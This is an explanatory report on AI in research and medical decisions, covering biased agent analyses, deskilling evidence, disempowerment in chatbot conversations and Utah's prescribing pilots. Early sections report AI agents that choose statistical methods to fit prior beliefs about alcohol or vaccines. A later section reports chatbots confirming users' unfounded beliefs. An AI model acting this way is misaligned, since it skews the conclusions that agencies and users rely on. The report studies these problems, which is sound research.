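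A person can rationally draw different conclusions from the same data. Suppose someone starts out 80% sure that alcohol causes a cancer and 2% sure that a vaccine does. If the data in each case are 20 times as likely when the exposure is harmful, Bayes' rule raises these probabilities to about 99% and 29%. The person should then believe the first claim and doubt the second. But a health agency that asks an AI agent what its data show may not want the agent's earlier beliefs mixed into the answer, and may not know what those beliefs are.

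Yang also found signs that some agents chose methods to suit their beliefs. Claude Opus 4.8 preferred an analysis that adjusted for later visits or medication in 66% of vaccine runs but only 6% of alcohol runs. Yang then created data in which the exposure was harmless and the same adjustment made it look harmful. With those data, Opus never preferred the adjustment, and GLM-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash preferred it only in some alcohol runs. If the agents had chosen the adjustment for vaccines on scientific grounds, they should have used it for vaccines with both sets of data.

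Clearer instructions reduced the difference between GLM-5.2's verdicts on alcohol and vaccination. The difference was 88 points at first, 72 when Yang specified that the question was about the exposure's total effect, and 54 when the instructions also made clear that the visits and medication came after the exposure. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have released newer models since, so a buyer would need to repeat the test.

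People can also give an agent a belief on purpose. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) had agents with opposing views analyse the same data on questions such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and then chose one to report. The two sides' results were almost the same in the first round but gradually moved apart. On immigration, the final gap was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. When the team scrambled the data to remove any real link, the two sides still reached opposing conclusions, though the gap was smaller.

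However, in *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), giving two agents an anti-immigration belief moved each agent's average estimate by only about 0.001 standard deviations. The results may differ because Miao and colleagues' agents did more searching, since the gap between those agents appeared only after several rounds. A company can test its own agent by changing the labels on a dataset and seeing whether the conclusion changes.

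### How far checking can go

These experiments also test the reply that people can check parts of an open-ended decision. Yang's medical task clearly has such a part. An estimate of an exposure's total effect should not adjust for things the exposure may have changed, and a reviewer can catch an analysis that does.

The reports in Miao and colleagues' study were much harder to fault. An AI reviewer found no major errors in 137 of 160 reports (86%). Human experts checked a sample of 40, with three experts per report, and a majority found no major errors in 31 (78%). The approved reports still reached opposing conclusions. The experts also often disagreed with each other, so whether a report had a major error was partly a matter of judgment.

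Miao and colleagues therefore propose measuring how unusual a result is with an m-value, the probability that a reasonable analysis would produce a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. If 30 of 1,000 reasonable analyses of the farm data found a gain at least as large as the analyst's, the m-value would be 0.03. In the human study of immigration, 13.5% of the reported analyses were among the most extreme 5% of reasonable analyses, which suggests that some researchers had favoured striking results.

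A low m-value doesn't show that an analysis is wrong, because an unusual method may be the best one. The m-value also depends on which analyses count as reasonable. Miao and colleagues use AI agents to generate them, so any tendencies the agents share will affect the result. But the farming board could use the m-value to check whether its analyst's estimate was typical or depended on rare choices.

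People can also check forecasts about research. *rTaste* (2026) had AI agents propose small experiments based on a recent paper, then compared the agents' predictions with the results. It found that the agents were worse at judging their own proposals. This kind of test can show whether an agent can predict an experiment's result, but not whether the question was worth asking. Laboratories seem to have left that judgment to people. *rTaste* cites a METR assessment that found no evidence that any of four leading AI labs relied on agents to set research agendas.

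Human opinion is also an unsteady standard for such judgments. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) had 63 researchers rate the same research idea more than once. The consistency of their overall ratings was only about 0.59 to 0.74, where 1 is perfect. An AI that gave the same rating each time could therefore match a researcher's first rating but not the second. But the researchers were consistent in how much weight they gave to qualities such as originality and feasibility, so it may be easier to judge an AI against a person's criteria than against a single rating.

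Checking how an agent did its work also leaves part of the decision open. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, a November 2026 report on interviews with 17 scientists, says that someone who hands data analysis to an agent needs to know which methods it used and whether the results are reproducible. In the farming trial, an analyst could have known both and still not considered whether to weight large farms more heavily.

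### Moral advice from AI

People who ask an AI for moral advice can't look up its accuracy, so they may look at its reasons instead. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, 121 people read advice from three AI advisers on eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion that would mean less time with their children. The researchers first used a questionnaire to measure each person's values. One adviser shared the person's values and recommended the decision those values seemed to favour. Another recommended the same decision for different reasons. The third shared the person's values but recommended the opposite decision. For a parent who put family first, it might recommend the promotion because the extra money would help the children.

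When deciding whom to ask, people chose the third adviser 40% of the time, somewhat more often than either of the others. They may have wanted someone who cared about the same things but could show them another side. The preference was fairly mild, since random choice would give 33%. The "opposite" decision was also opposite only to what the questionnaire implied, so the person might have preferred it anyway.

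The preference weakened when people considered using the advisers for new tasks, and more of them wanted an adviser that also agreed with their decision. As the AI's role grew, more people refused all three, from 12% for asking for advice to 38% for letting the AI act for them. The choices were hypothetical, so people might behave differently with a real assistant. But the change makes sense, because someone can learn from an adviser's disagreement and then ignore the advice, whereas an assistant that acts on its own conclusion may turn down a job the person wanted.

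### Giving facts to AI and values to people

*The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World* (Schneier, 2025) proposes that AI should answer factual questions once it is more accurate than people, and that people should keep decisions about values. Whether a tumour is cancerous is a factual question, but the right immigration policy depends on what a society cares about. People could set the rules, and machines could apply them and pass hard cases back to people.

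One reader of the essay objected that a society might reject driverless cars even if they killed fewer people, because it found deaths caused by machines less acceptable. Schneier could accept this, since it only shows that the facts about safety don't settle the policy. Another reader argued that people's moral answers depend on things like the weather and whether they have had lunch, and that if people could agree on how to combine their values, an AI might find the best policy more easily than they could. But people often disagree about how to combine their values, and who has the authority to settle that is a separate question.

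If an AI became better than people at ethics or politics, whether people should keep making these decisions would depend on why they should make them now. If the reason is that people are more skilled, it would no longer hold once AI overtook them, as it did in chess. But if people have a right to decide how they live, an AI's greater skill wouldn't justify taking these decisions away from them.

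Schneier's rule also requires someone to sort the questions first. In the farming trial, the choice between weighting every farm equally and weighting by production is partly about whom the cooperative is meant to serve. Equal weighting puts more emphasis on the typical member, while weighting by production puts more on total output. Many organisations would probably still class this and the rest of the trial's first four decisions as technical and leave them to the AI.

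### Facts and values in a treatment choice

An example with invented numbers shows how far facts and values can be separated. A patient with a slow-growing cancer has to choose between surgery and regular monitoring.

| Outcome within ten years | Surgery | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Death from the cancer | 4% | 7% |
| Lasting incontinence | 20% | 5% |

Let v be how bad the patient thinks lasting incontinence would be, on a scale from 0 (no harm) to 1 (as bad as dying of the cancer). The expected loss is 0.04 + 0.20v for surgery and 0.07 + 0.05v for monitoring, so surgery is better if v is below 0.2. Like the weight given to a missed case in the screening example, v is a value judgment. An AI could estimate the four percentages, a doctor could compare them with past patients' outcomes, and the patient could supply v.

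But the percentages already contain some value judgments, because someone had to decide what counts as incontinence. If the table included only patients who need pads every day, the figures might fall to 8% and 3%, and surgery would be better for any v below 0.6. The patient would probably also give daily pads a higher v than an occasional leak, but only if someone explained which of the two the figures described.

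The table may also leave out what matters most to the patient. Someone who looks after a disabled partner might care most about the weeks of recovery after surgery, while someone else might dread living for years with an untreated cancer. An AI that gave perfect answers about death and incontinence would miss both concerns unless someone raised them. Benk and Sokol have in mind situations like this, where people are still working out what the decision is about.

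The patient may not have a settled v before the conversation either, and the way an AI presents the facts could change it. Yang cites an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which people chose differently between life-saving programmes when the description changed from lives saved to lives lost. Similarly, "96% survive" and "4% die" might lead a patient to different choices.

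Values can depend on facts too. A patient may give incontinence a high v because they expect to have to stop swimming. A doctor or an AI could check that prediction against the experience of earlier patients. If most of them kept swimming, the patient might reasonably lower v.

Even a rough idea of v can show how accurate the AI needs to be. If the patient puts v at 0.5, monitoring is better, with an expected loss of 0.095 compared with 0.14 for surgery. Monitoring would still be better even if surgery prevented twice as many deaths as the AI estimated, so this patient can rely on the AI's survival figures even if they are quite inaccurate. For a patient with v close to 0.2, a small error in the figures could change the answer, and so could another conversation about what living with incontinence would be like.

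## How reliance on AI changes human skill

When a patient chooses between surgery and monitoring, a doctor can check the AI's survival figures against the outcomes of earlier patients. Doctors learn to do this by working through cases themselves, and they do less of that once an AI does it for them. *The Capability Transfer* (2026), a paper on AI and expertise, points out that when advice is usually right, following it is rational every time, even though the person loses a little practice by doing so.

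Relying on AI can weaken human skill, which can then lead to more reliance. Suppose a hospital's AI is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, and a reviewer corrects 40% of its errors but changes 3% of its right answers to wrong ones. Review removes 40 errors and adds 27, which leaves 87. After two years of mostly approving the AI's answers, the reviewer catches only 25% of the errors. Review now removes 25 errors and adds 27, which leaves 102. The hospital will correctly find from its records that the AI does better without the reviewer, although the AI hasn't improved. If the hospital then ends the review, the reviewer loses what practice remained, and there may be nobody left who would notice if the AI got worse.

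### The colonoscopy studies

The best-known evidence of this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced software for spotting growths in late 2021. The software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the doctors worked both with and without it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). In the three months after, they found one in 145 of the 648 examinations they did without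 AI (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and adjusting for patients' age and sex made almost no difference.

On days with AI, the rate was 25.3%. A hospital that compared only the days with and without AI would have credited the software with a gain of almost three percentage points, even though both rates were lower than the doctors' rate before they started using it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI in this way.

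But the study was observational and had no comparison centres without AI, so something else that changed that winter could explain the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, weeks after the AI arrived. The centres used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. These patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex don't capture. Busier doctors may also have looked less carefully, and the study has no data on how long they looked. Detection rates fell the most at the two centres where they had been highest, as would happen if those earlier rates had been partly luck.

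*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
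| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was gone, neither group's rate differed from its starting rate by more than chance could explain. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when their unaided work was measured, so the decline there may have been temporary. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from the AI, and if they were largely ignoring it, their skills were unlikely to fade.

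*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) covers three years at one Japanese centre that put AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection in the rooms without AI didn't decline. A temporary effect would not explain this, because AI was in use in the other rooms throughout. However, doctors may have improved with experience over the three years, which could hide a loss of skill. One study found a decline and two found none, so a lasting loss of skill from a few months of AI looks unlikely. The drop in the Polish study may have come from the change in patients.

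If the drop was real, it looks more like reduced attention than lost knowledge. Doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience are unlikely to forget in three months what an adenoma looks like. *The Capability Transfer* describes an experiment that supports this interpretation. When AI advice appeared automatically, people suspended judgment 1% of the time, down from 35%, although the advice was almost always wrong. Rewarding accuracy made people more careful with and without AI, and the experimenters concluded that AI changes people's willingness to use their judgment, not their ability to use it.

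Over longer periods, people also seem to lose the capacity to do the work themselves. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. In aviation, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), automation leaves pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakens their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose a failure and decide what to do next, all of which they need to do when the automation fails.

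### Beginners who never learn the skill

A beginner who works with AI from the start may never acquire the skills that experienced doctors and pilots had before they used it. Some writers call this never-skilling. It is harder to detect than a decline in skill because a beginner has no earlier record to compare with.

The best recent evidence from another profession is a randomised trial with 52 software developers, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). The developers completed a task with a programming library that was new to them, half with an AI assistant and half without. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The AI group did particularly badly at finding errors in code, a skill people need to check an AI's work. Using AI also didn't make them significantly faster on average.

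The developers without AI ran into more errors, and The Decoder reports that working through these apparently helped them grasp the main concepts. Developers who used the AI mainly to ask conceptual questions learned more than those who had it write the code. But the developers chose how to use the AI, so those who asked questions may have been more eager to learn. The trial also covered only one short task, so it can't show whether the gap would last after both groups had used the library for a few months.

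The effect of AI on skill also depends on the tool's design. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues with nearly 1,000 high-school students. An ordinary chatbot raised scores on mathematics practice by 48%, but on a later exam without AI, the students who had used it scored 17% lower than students who had not used a chatbot. A second chatbot, which guided students instead of giving them solutions, raised practice scores by 127% and did not lower exam scores. A school that looked only at practice scores would have missed the harm from the first chatbot. Tsipursky also cites a study suggesting that inexperienced employees can keep what they learn with AI's help.

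People may also drift towards the more harmful kind of use when help is easy to get. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found in a logic-puzzle experiment that people asked for AI help more often when it was easier to get, and that those who asked for it did worse once it was gone. Some of them may have asked because they were already struggling, so the help may not have caused all of the difference.

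Employers rely on junior work both to get tasks done and to train new staff. A law firm that gives its routine drafting to AI still gets the drafts, but its trainees may reach the difficult cases without having done the easy ones. The firm's ordinary records won't show this. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that data on AI use reveal more about how people apply the skills they already have than about whether newcomers are gaining any. The paper claims that nobody is measuring learning well enough to know whether AI is already eroding it on a large scale.

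### Handing over personal decisions

People can also stop using their own judgment in private life, where no employer is checking. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude during one week in December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's values, so they mostly measured the potential for this, in three forms:

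- Reality distortion, as when the AI confirms a user's unfounded belief in a conspiracy against them.
- Value judgment distortion, as when a user lets the AI decide whether a partner is a bad person.
- Action distortion, as when a user repeatedly asks what to write to a partner and sends the AI's words unchanged.

One Claude model first filtered out conversations where harm was hardly relevant, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model rated the potential for each form of harm in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. If a rating was moderate or severe, it also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user who regretted sending a message and wrote "it wasn't me".

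Severe potential for distortion was rare. The most common form, reality distortion, reached that level in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two forms did so less often, but each still in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any form appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of those about software. Signs of actual harm appeared in 0.048% of all conversations for reality distortion and 0.018% for action distortion. There were none for value judgments.

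These rates are rough. The model's ratings were within one level of a person's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement. Errors also matter more when the outcome is rare. If the model wrongly rated just one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for about two thirds of the 0.076%. But the figures for actual harm miss anyone who follows bad advice and never returns to complain, so Sharma and colleagues regard them as a probable lower bound.

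The method also can't track a person across conversations, or show what they would have decided alone or after asking a friend. Nor does it measure skill, since someone who lets Claude write a difficult message may still be able to write one.

User ratings are little help in finding these cases. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of positive ratings than average. Conversations in which users had acted on the AI's words and shown signs of regret were rated lower than average, but those ratings came after the harm. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential grew between late 2024 and late 2025, though this could reflect a change in who gives ratings.

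### When losing a skill does no harm

Few people mind that calculators have made them worse at mental arithmetic. Similarly, Sharma and colleagues don't count it as disempowerment when sailors who have GPS can no longer navigate by the stars. Belshaw (2026), in *On deskilling, mis-skilling, and never-skilling*, argues that giving up a skill can be a sensible choice when it no longer has any value to the person. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* adds that evidence from earlier technologies mostly goes against the fear that tools make people less capable.

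The calculator is a good example because it meets three conditions that many AI systems don't. It gives the right answer practically every time. Its failures are easy to notice, because a flat battery leaves a blank screen rather than a plausible wrong number. And nobody has to do the sum by hand to supervise it.

GPS meets the first condition better than the second. Before the ship Royal Majesty ran aground, its GPS had lost the satellite signal, but the navigation system kept showing a position that looked normal. When a language model makes up a court case, the wrong answer likewise looks just like a right one.

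The first condition can be put into numbers for colonoscopy. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% where AI became available and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% elsewhere. Suppose AI raises detection by 4 percentage points when it is on, and doctors' reliance on it lowers detection by 6 points when it is off, as the Polish study might suggest. Patients as a group would be better off as long as the AI was on for more than 60% of examinations. A hospital that always used AI would lose very little from an occasional breakdown.

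But colonoscopy doesn't meet the third condition. The software can mark only what the camera shows, and the doctor has to steer the camera, look behind folds and decide what to remove. If doctors look less carefully because they expect the AI to catch everything, the camera will show less of the colon for the AI to check. Skills like these are worth keeping even when the AI is nearly always available. A hospital could more safely let its staff forget how to calculate the detection rate by hand.

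### Keeping skills alive

The most obvious remedy is regular work without AI. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) studied staff who plan radiation treatment for cancer. One said she had become slower without the AI tool, and a doctor made at least one plan a week without it to keep in practice. The Decoder reported that experts who responded to the Polish study also called for regular practice without AI, along with training and monitoring.

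There is little evidence yet that practicing without AI prevents deskilling. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Lenharo that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now". The Polish study gives some reason for doubt. Its doctors still did almost half of their examinations without AI after it arrived, far more practice than one case a week, and their detection rate fell anyway. If the change in patients caused the drop, it isn't evidence against practice. But if reduced attention was the cause, working without AI on some days wasn't enough to prevent the drop.

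Practice may need feedback to be useful. A doctor who misses an adenoma on a day without AI usually never finds out, and so can't learn from it. A radiologist could instead read old scans without AI, then check the known outcomes to see which diseases they missed. This would also avoid putting patients at risk. If AI adds 4 percentage points to the adenoma detection rate, every 1,000 colonoscopies done without it for practice would leave about 40 more people with undetected adenomas. Old scans can't train every skill, though, such as steering the camera during a colonoscopy.

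For beginners, the evidence is better for changing how the AI helps. The guided chatbot in Bastani and colleagues' experiment avoided the harm of the ordinary one, although it didn't make students better at working alone. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that people left less of their thinking to an AI assistant when feedback prompted them to reflect on how they were thinking. That is promising, but only a step towards keeping or gaining a skill.

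Tests without AI can at least show who has the skill. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers on a practice site that doesn't enforce limits on AI. A practice style linked to AI was associated with slower growth in skill among most users, but not among those connected to elite contests that forbid AI. This is probably because the contests select people who use AI to add to their practice rather than replace it. An employer could similarly have trainees complete a few tasks without AI before they start reviewing an AI's work, and repeat the test each year with everyone who reviews it.

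## Safeguards and legal limits on AI decisions

Testing reviewers without AI can show whether they still have the skill to catch its errors, but no reviewer catches every kind of failure. A doctor who checks a tenth of an AI's prescriptions will learn roughly how often it is wrong, but will probably never see the one patient in 5,000 whom it seriously harms. An institution therefore has to work out how an AI might fail before choosing safeguards.

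### Matching safeguards to failures

For ordinary errors, auditing a random sample is usually the cheapest safeguard. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 decisions a month and gets 2% of them wrong. Auditors who check a random 500 will find about ten errors and can estimate the error rate at 2%, give or take 1.2 percentage points. That is precise enough to decide whether the AI is still worth using, but about 190 errors remain uncorrected. Audits are also poor at finding rare faults. If a fault affects two decisions a month, a 5% sample has only about a 10% chance of including at least one of them. As with any second opinion, auditors should judge each case before they see the AI's answer.

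An institution can keep AI away from cases where one error could kill someone, since waiting for an audit to measure the error rate would be too dangerous. Utah, which has let several companies try out medical AI, follows this principle. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state is less willing to test AI on a task when a wrong answer could do more harm or the harm would be harder to undo. For example, no company may use AI there to prescribe controlled substances. However, people whose cases the AI isn't allowed to handle still wait as long as before, even if it would have served them well.

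A limit on scope works only if the system can tell which cases fall outside it. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has used AI in Utah to renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs, some of which are safe only with regular blood tests. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) quotes researchers who found no public evidence that the AI could see the test results: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." Limits also tend to loosen over time. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, the health law professor Michelle Mello warns that people approve one use of AI and soon find they have allowed far more than they intended.

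Monitoring for drift means watching for changes in the cases, the AI's answers or the outcomes. Suppose a breast screening AI normally flags 3% of scans, or about 30 in each batch of 1,000. The number will vary by chance but nearly always stay between 14 and 46, so a clinic could investigate any batch outside that range. If a new X-ray machine doubles the number to 60, the first batch will almost certainly fall outside it. But if ten women in each batch have cancer and the AI starts catching eight of them instead of nine, the number of flagged scans only falls from 30 to 29, which is too small a change for the clinic to notice.

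To find that kind of decline, the clinic needs to know who turned out to have cancer, which can take years. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, a 2026 paper on AI for eye disease, points out that systems that work without a clinician gain speed and reach but lose continual feedback. Having people read some of the scans the AI cleared would restore some of that feedback.

A fault that affects every decision calls for a backup that doesn't share the fault. If two systems each fail in 1% of months, independently of each other, both will be down in one month out of 10,000. If a tenth of each system's failures come from something they share, such as a cloud provider, both will be down in about 11 months out of 10,000.

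People are often the most independent backup for an AI, but they are expensive to keep in reserve. Suppose an AI clears 600 of a clinic's 1,000 weekly scans by itself. To go back to having two radiologists read every scan, the clinic would need 1,200 more readings a week, or 20 hours of work at a minute each. A clinic that has cut its staff to fit the smaller workload no longer has enough radiologists to do this. Even with enough staff, a clinic won't know to switch back until someone notices that the AI is failing.

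Appeals give people a way to challenge decisions that wronged them, even if the system does well on average. But appeals take staff time and leave many errors uncorrected. Suppose an AI wrongly rejects 100 claims for benefits. If 20 of those people appeal and 14 win, 86 wrong decisions stand. People with little time or money are probably the least likely to appeal, and a woman whose cancer the AI missed doesn't know there is a decision to challenge.

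Successful appeals may also leave the fault in place. Australia's Robodebt scheme used a simple automated calculation, not modern AI. It averaged people's yearly income across fortnights and wrongly calculated that many had claimed too much in benefits. A royal commission reported in 2023 that tribunal members had been ruling against such debts since 2017. The government didn't challenge those rulings, but it kept using the method until late 2019. It later repaid more than A$700 million.

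### Utah's acne pilot

Utah's newest prescribing pilot combines several of these safeguards. On 5 October 2026 the company Nolla Health announced that the state had authorised its AI to issue new prescriptions for acne, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). The AI chooses from preapproved treatments based on photographs of the patient's face and other medical information.

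The AI can prescribe only low-risk drugs that patients put on their skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It must turn away, or pass to a physician, anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne. Nolla's contract with the state, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), lasts 12 months and is not an endorsement of the product.

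Physicians check less as the pilot goes on, but published accounts of the stages differ. The table compares the plan reported in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) with the stages the state's FAQ describes for this kind of pilot in general.

| Stage | Reported plan for Nolla | State FAQ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients | Two physicians independently approve every prescription |
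| 2 | The AI prescribes, and a physician reviews its decisions daily, up to 500 patients | The AI prescribes, and physicians review its decisions weekly |
| 3 | A physician reviews a weekly sample | Physicians review a monthly sample of at least 10% |

If the first 100 prescriptions contain no errors, the rule of three (3/n) gives an upper bound of about 3% on the error rate. After 500 prescriptions without an error, the bound is 0.6%, or six patients in 1,000. That may be good enough for a cream whose most likely harm is sore skin. But if a serious reaction affects one patient in 1,000, there is about a 61% chance that none of the first 500 patients will have it.

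The bound also applies only to patients like those the AI has already treated. Skin conditions can look different on dark skin, and if only five of the first 100 patients had dark skin, five good results would leave an upper bound of about 45% for that group. The pilot could address this by counting each group's cases separately. Utah made a similar change to Doctronic's renewal pilot. Physicians originally had to approve the first 250 renewals across all drugs, but now they must approve the first 250 in each group of medicines.

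Under the FAQ's terms, Nolla's AI can advance only if physicians agree with it in at least 95% of cases and it never misses a "hard stop", such as a pregnancy, that should have prevented a prescription. These requirements apply "across hundreds of cases", and the more cases there are, the less likely an AI below the 95% threshold is to pass by chance. An AI with a true agreement rate of 93% would have about a 29% chance of reaching 95% over 100 cases, but only about a 5% chance over 500.

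A physician's approval doesn't prove that the outcome will be good. A physician who sees the same photographs and answers as the AI could make the same mistake, such as diagnosing rosacea as acne. A second physician can catch careless errors but would lack the same information. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations in real cases, which is encouraging but doesn't show how many patients got better. Contacting patients after about three months, when the creams have had time to work, would show whether their skin had cleared and whether they had experienced side effects or needed another doctor.

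The renewal pilot shows that a high agreement rate can leave an AI's safety and benefits uncertain. Doctronic reports 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. But according to Nonalgorithmic, data that journalists obtained show that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September. Among the renewals that the state's volunteer clinicians reviewed, 13 raised safety concerns on which both reviewers disagreed with the AI. That would be about 2% of 600 renewals but 0.6% of 2,317, so the figure is hard to interpret without the number reviewed. A safety concern also doesn't necessarily mean that a patient was injured. After about three months, the state had no reports of serious safety incidents but also no robust evidence of benefits, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

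### When a pilot should step back

Utah has published some triggers for returning to full human review. A company must report a critical system failure, a data breach or a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing every case.

These triggers suit failures that are sudden and easy to see. The FAQ lists no automatic trigger for a slow decline. A company that misses a benchmark can't advance to the next stage, but this restriction has no effect on a company already at the last stage. The state can end an agreement at any time and for any reason, so officials could still act on a decline if they noticed it.

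A rise in disagreement could be difficult to notice with a small sample. Suppose the AI writes 300 prescriptions a month and physicians review 30 of them. If they normally disagree with 4% of its decisions, a rule that sends the pilot back after four or more disagreements would be triggered by mistake in about 3% of months. But if the disagreement rate tripled to 12%, the rule would detect the change only about half the time in any one month. Physicians could review more cases or combine the results from several months, though combining months would leave more patients exposed before the rule was triggered.

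The pilot should probably return to full review after even one missed pregnancy, because the exclusion rules are supposed to prevent such errors entirely. A major update to the AI should probably trigger full review too. Full review requires enough physicians. If the AI were writing 200 prescriptions a day and two physicians had to approve each one, the company would have to find physicians for 400 reviews a day at very short notice, or make patients wait.

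It also matters who can suspend an AI system or reduce its role. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that it had learned of Doctronic's pilot of AI prescription renewals only after the system was live, and recommended suspending it immediately. The state refused, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026). The board objected that each renewal is a chance to adjust a dose or notice a side effect. Doctronic replied that physicians were overseeing every prescription in the first phase. Since then, the board has set up a working group that comments on new proposals, and the state has said that outside auditors will check companies' claims. But in April the board could not stop a pilot by itself, and the office that decides whether to continue one must also encourage innovation.

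### How IDx-DR became autonomous

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, in April 2018. It was the first AI in any medical specialty to receive permission to make a diagnosis by itself. The company had to show in a trial that the system worked before clinics could rely on it, whereas Utah is gathering much of its evidence while Nolla's AI treats patients.

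In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested IDx-DR on 900 people with diabetes at primary care clinics. They decided in advance that, to pass, the system had to detect more than 85% of patients with more than mild disease (its sensitivity) and correctly clear more than 82.5% of the others (its specificity). Its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity was 90.7%. It also produced a result for 96.1% of patients, which matters because a system could raise its accuracy by rejecting difficult photographs.

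Specialists at a reading centre made the reference diagnoses using wider photographs and a scan of the retina's layers, which IDx-DR was not given. This is a stronger standard than a physician's agreement, because the specialists could find disease that didn't show in the photographs IDx-DR used. But the trial didn't test whether fewer people went blind. Only 198 participants had more than mild disease, so the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, and the true figure could be below the pass mark.

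The authorised use was also narrow. *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI* describes it as detecting diabetic eye disease in adults with diabetes, with the result given at the clinic without a specialist interpreting the image. A positive result sends the patient to a specialist, who can correct a false alarm before any treatment starts. Patients whom the system wrongly clears have no such check until their next test.

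When the company wanted to use a cheaper handheld camera that photographs less of the retina, it ran a new study. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* reports that the study covered eight primary care sites in 2023 and that the FDA advised on its design and endpoints. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) also describes three trials of a rival system, with more than 1,200 patients in total, though most of the researchers work for its maker.

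Utah's approach is easier to defend for acne than it would be for a disease that can blind people. A patient can stop using a cream that irritates their skin, and a large trial might delay access for people who can't easily see a dermatologist. But it is unclear whether Nolla also needs the FDA's permission. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether the system is a medical device that needs federal review. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in automated renewals, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

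### Who is liable

The right to sue lets patients seek compensation and gives whoever is liable a reason to prevent errors. The manufacturer of IDx-DR accepts liability by contract instead of leaving it with the clinicians who use the system. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls this innovative but exceptional. The arrangement makes sense because the manufacturer can improve the system, while a family doctor who receives a result may have no way to check it.

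Utah divides responsibility differently, between a supervising physician and the company. Every prescription from Nolla's AI is issued under the physician's licence, even if no physician has seen it. The company must have insurance that covers AI errors or be able to pay claims itself. Its terms of service may not exclude liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the AI's output, and the state must have the chance to review the terms before launch.

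Doctronic's patients may find it harder to get compensation. Nonalgorithmic reports that the company's terms cap damages, require individual arbitration and deny that the service creates a physician-patient relationship. The company has malpractice insurance, and the state's agreement preserves patients' legal remedies. But a patient might have to work out whether to blame the developer, a physician who approved earlier renewals, the pharmacy or someone else. Mello said that American courts had not settled who is liable, mostly because nobody had brought the question before them.

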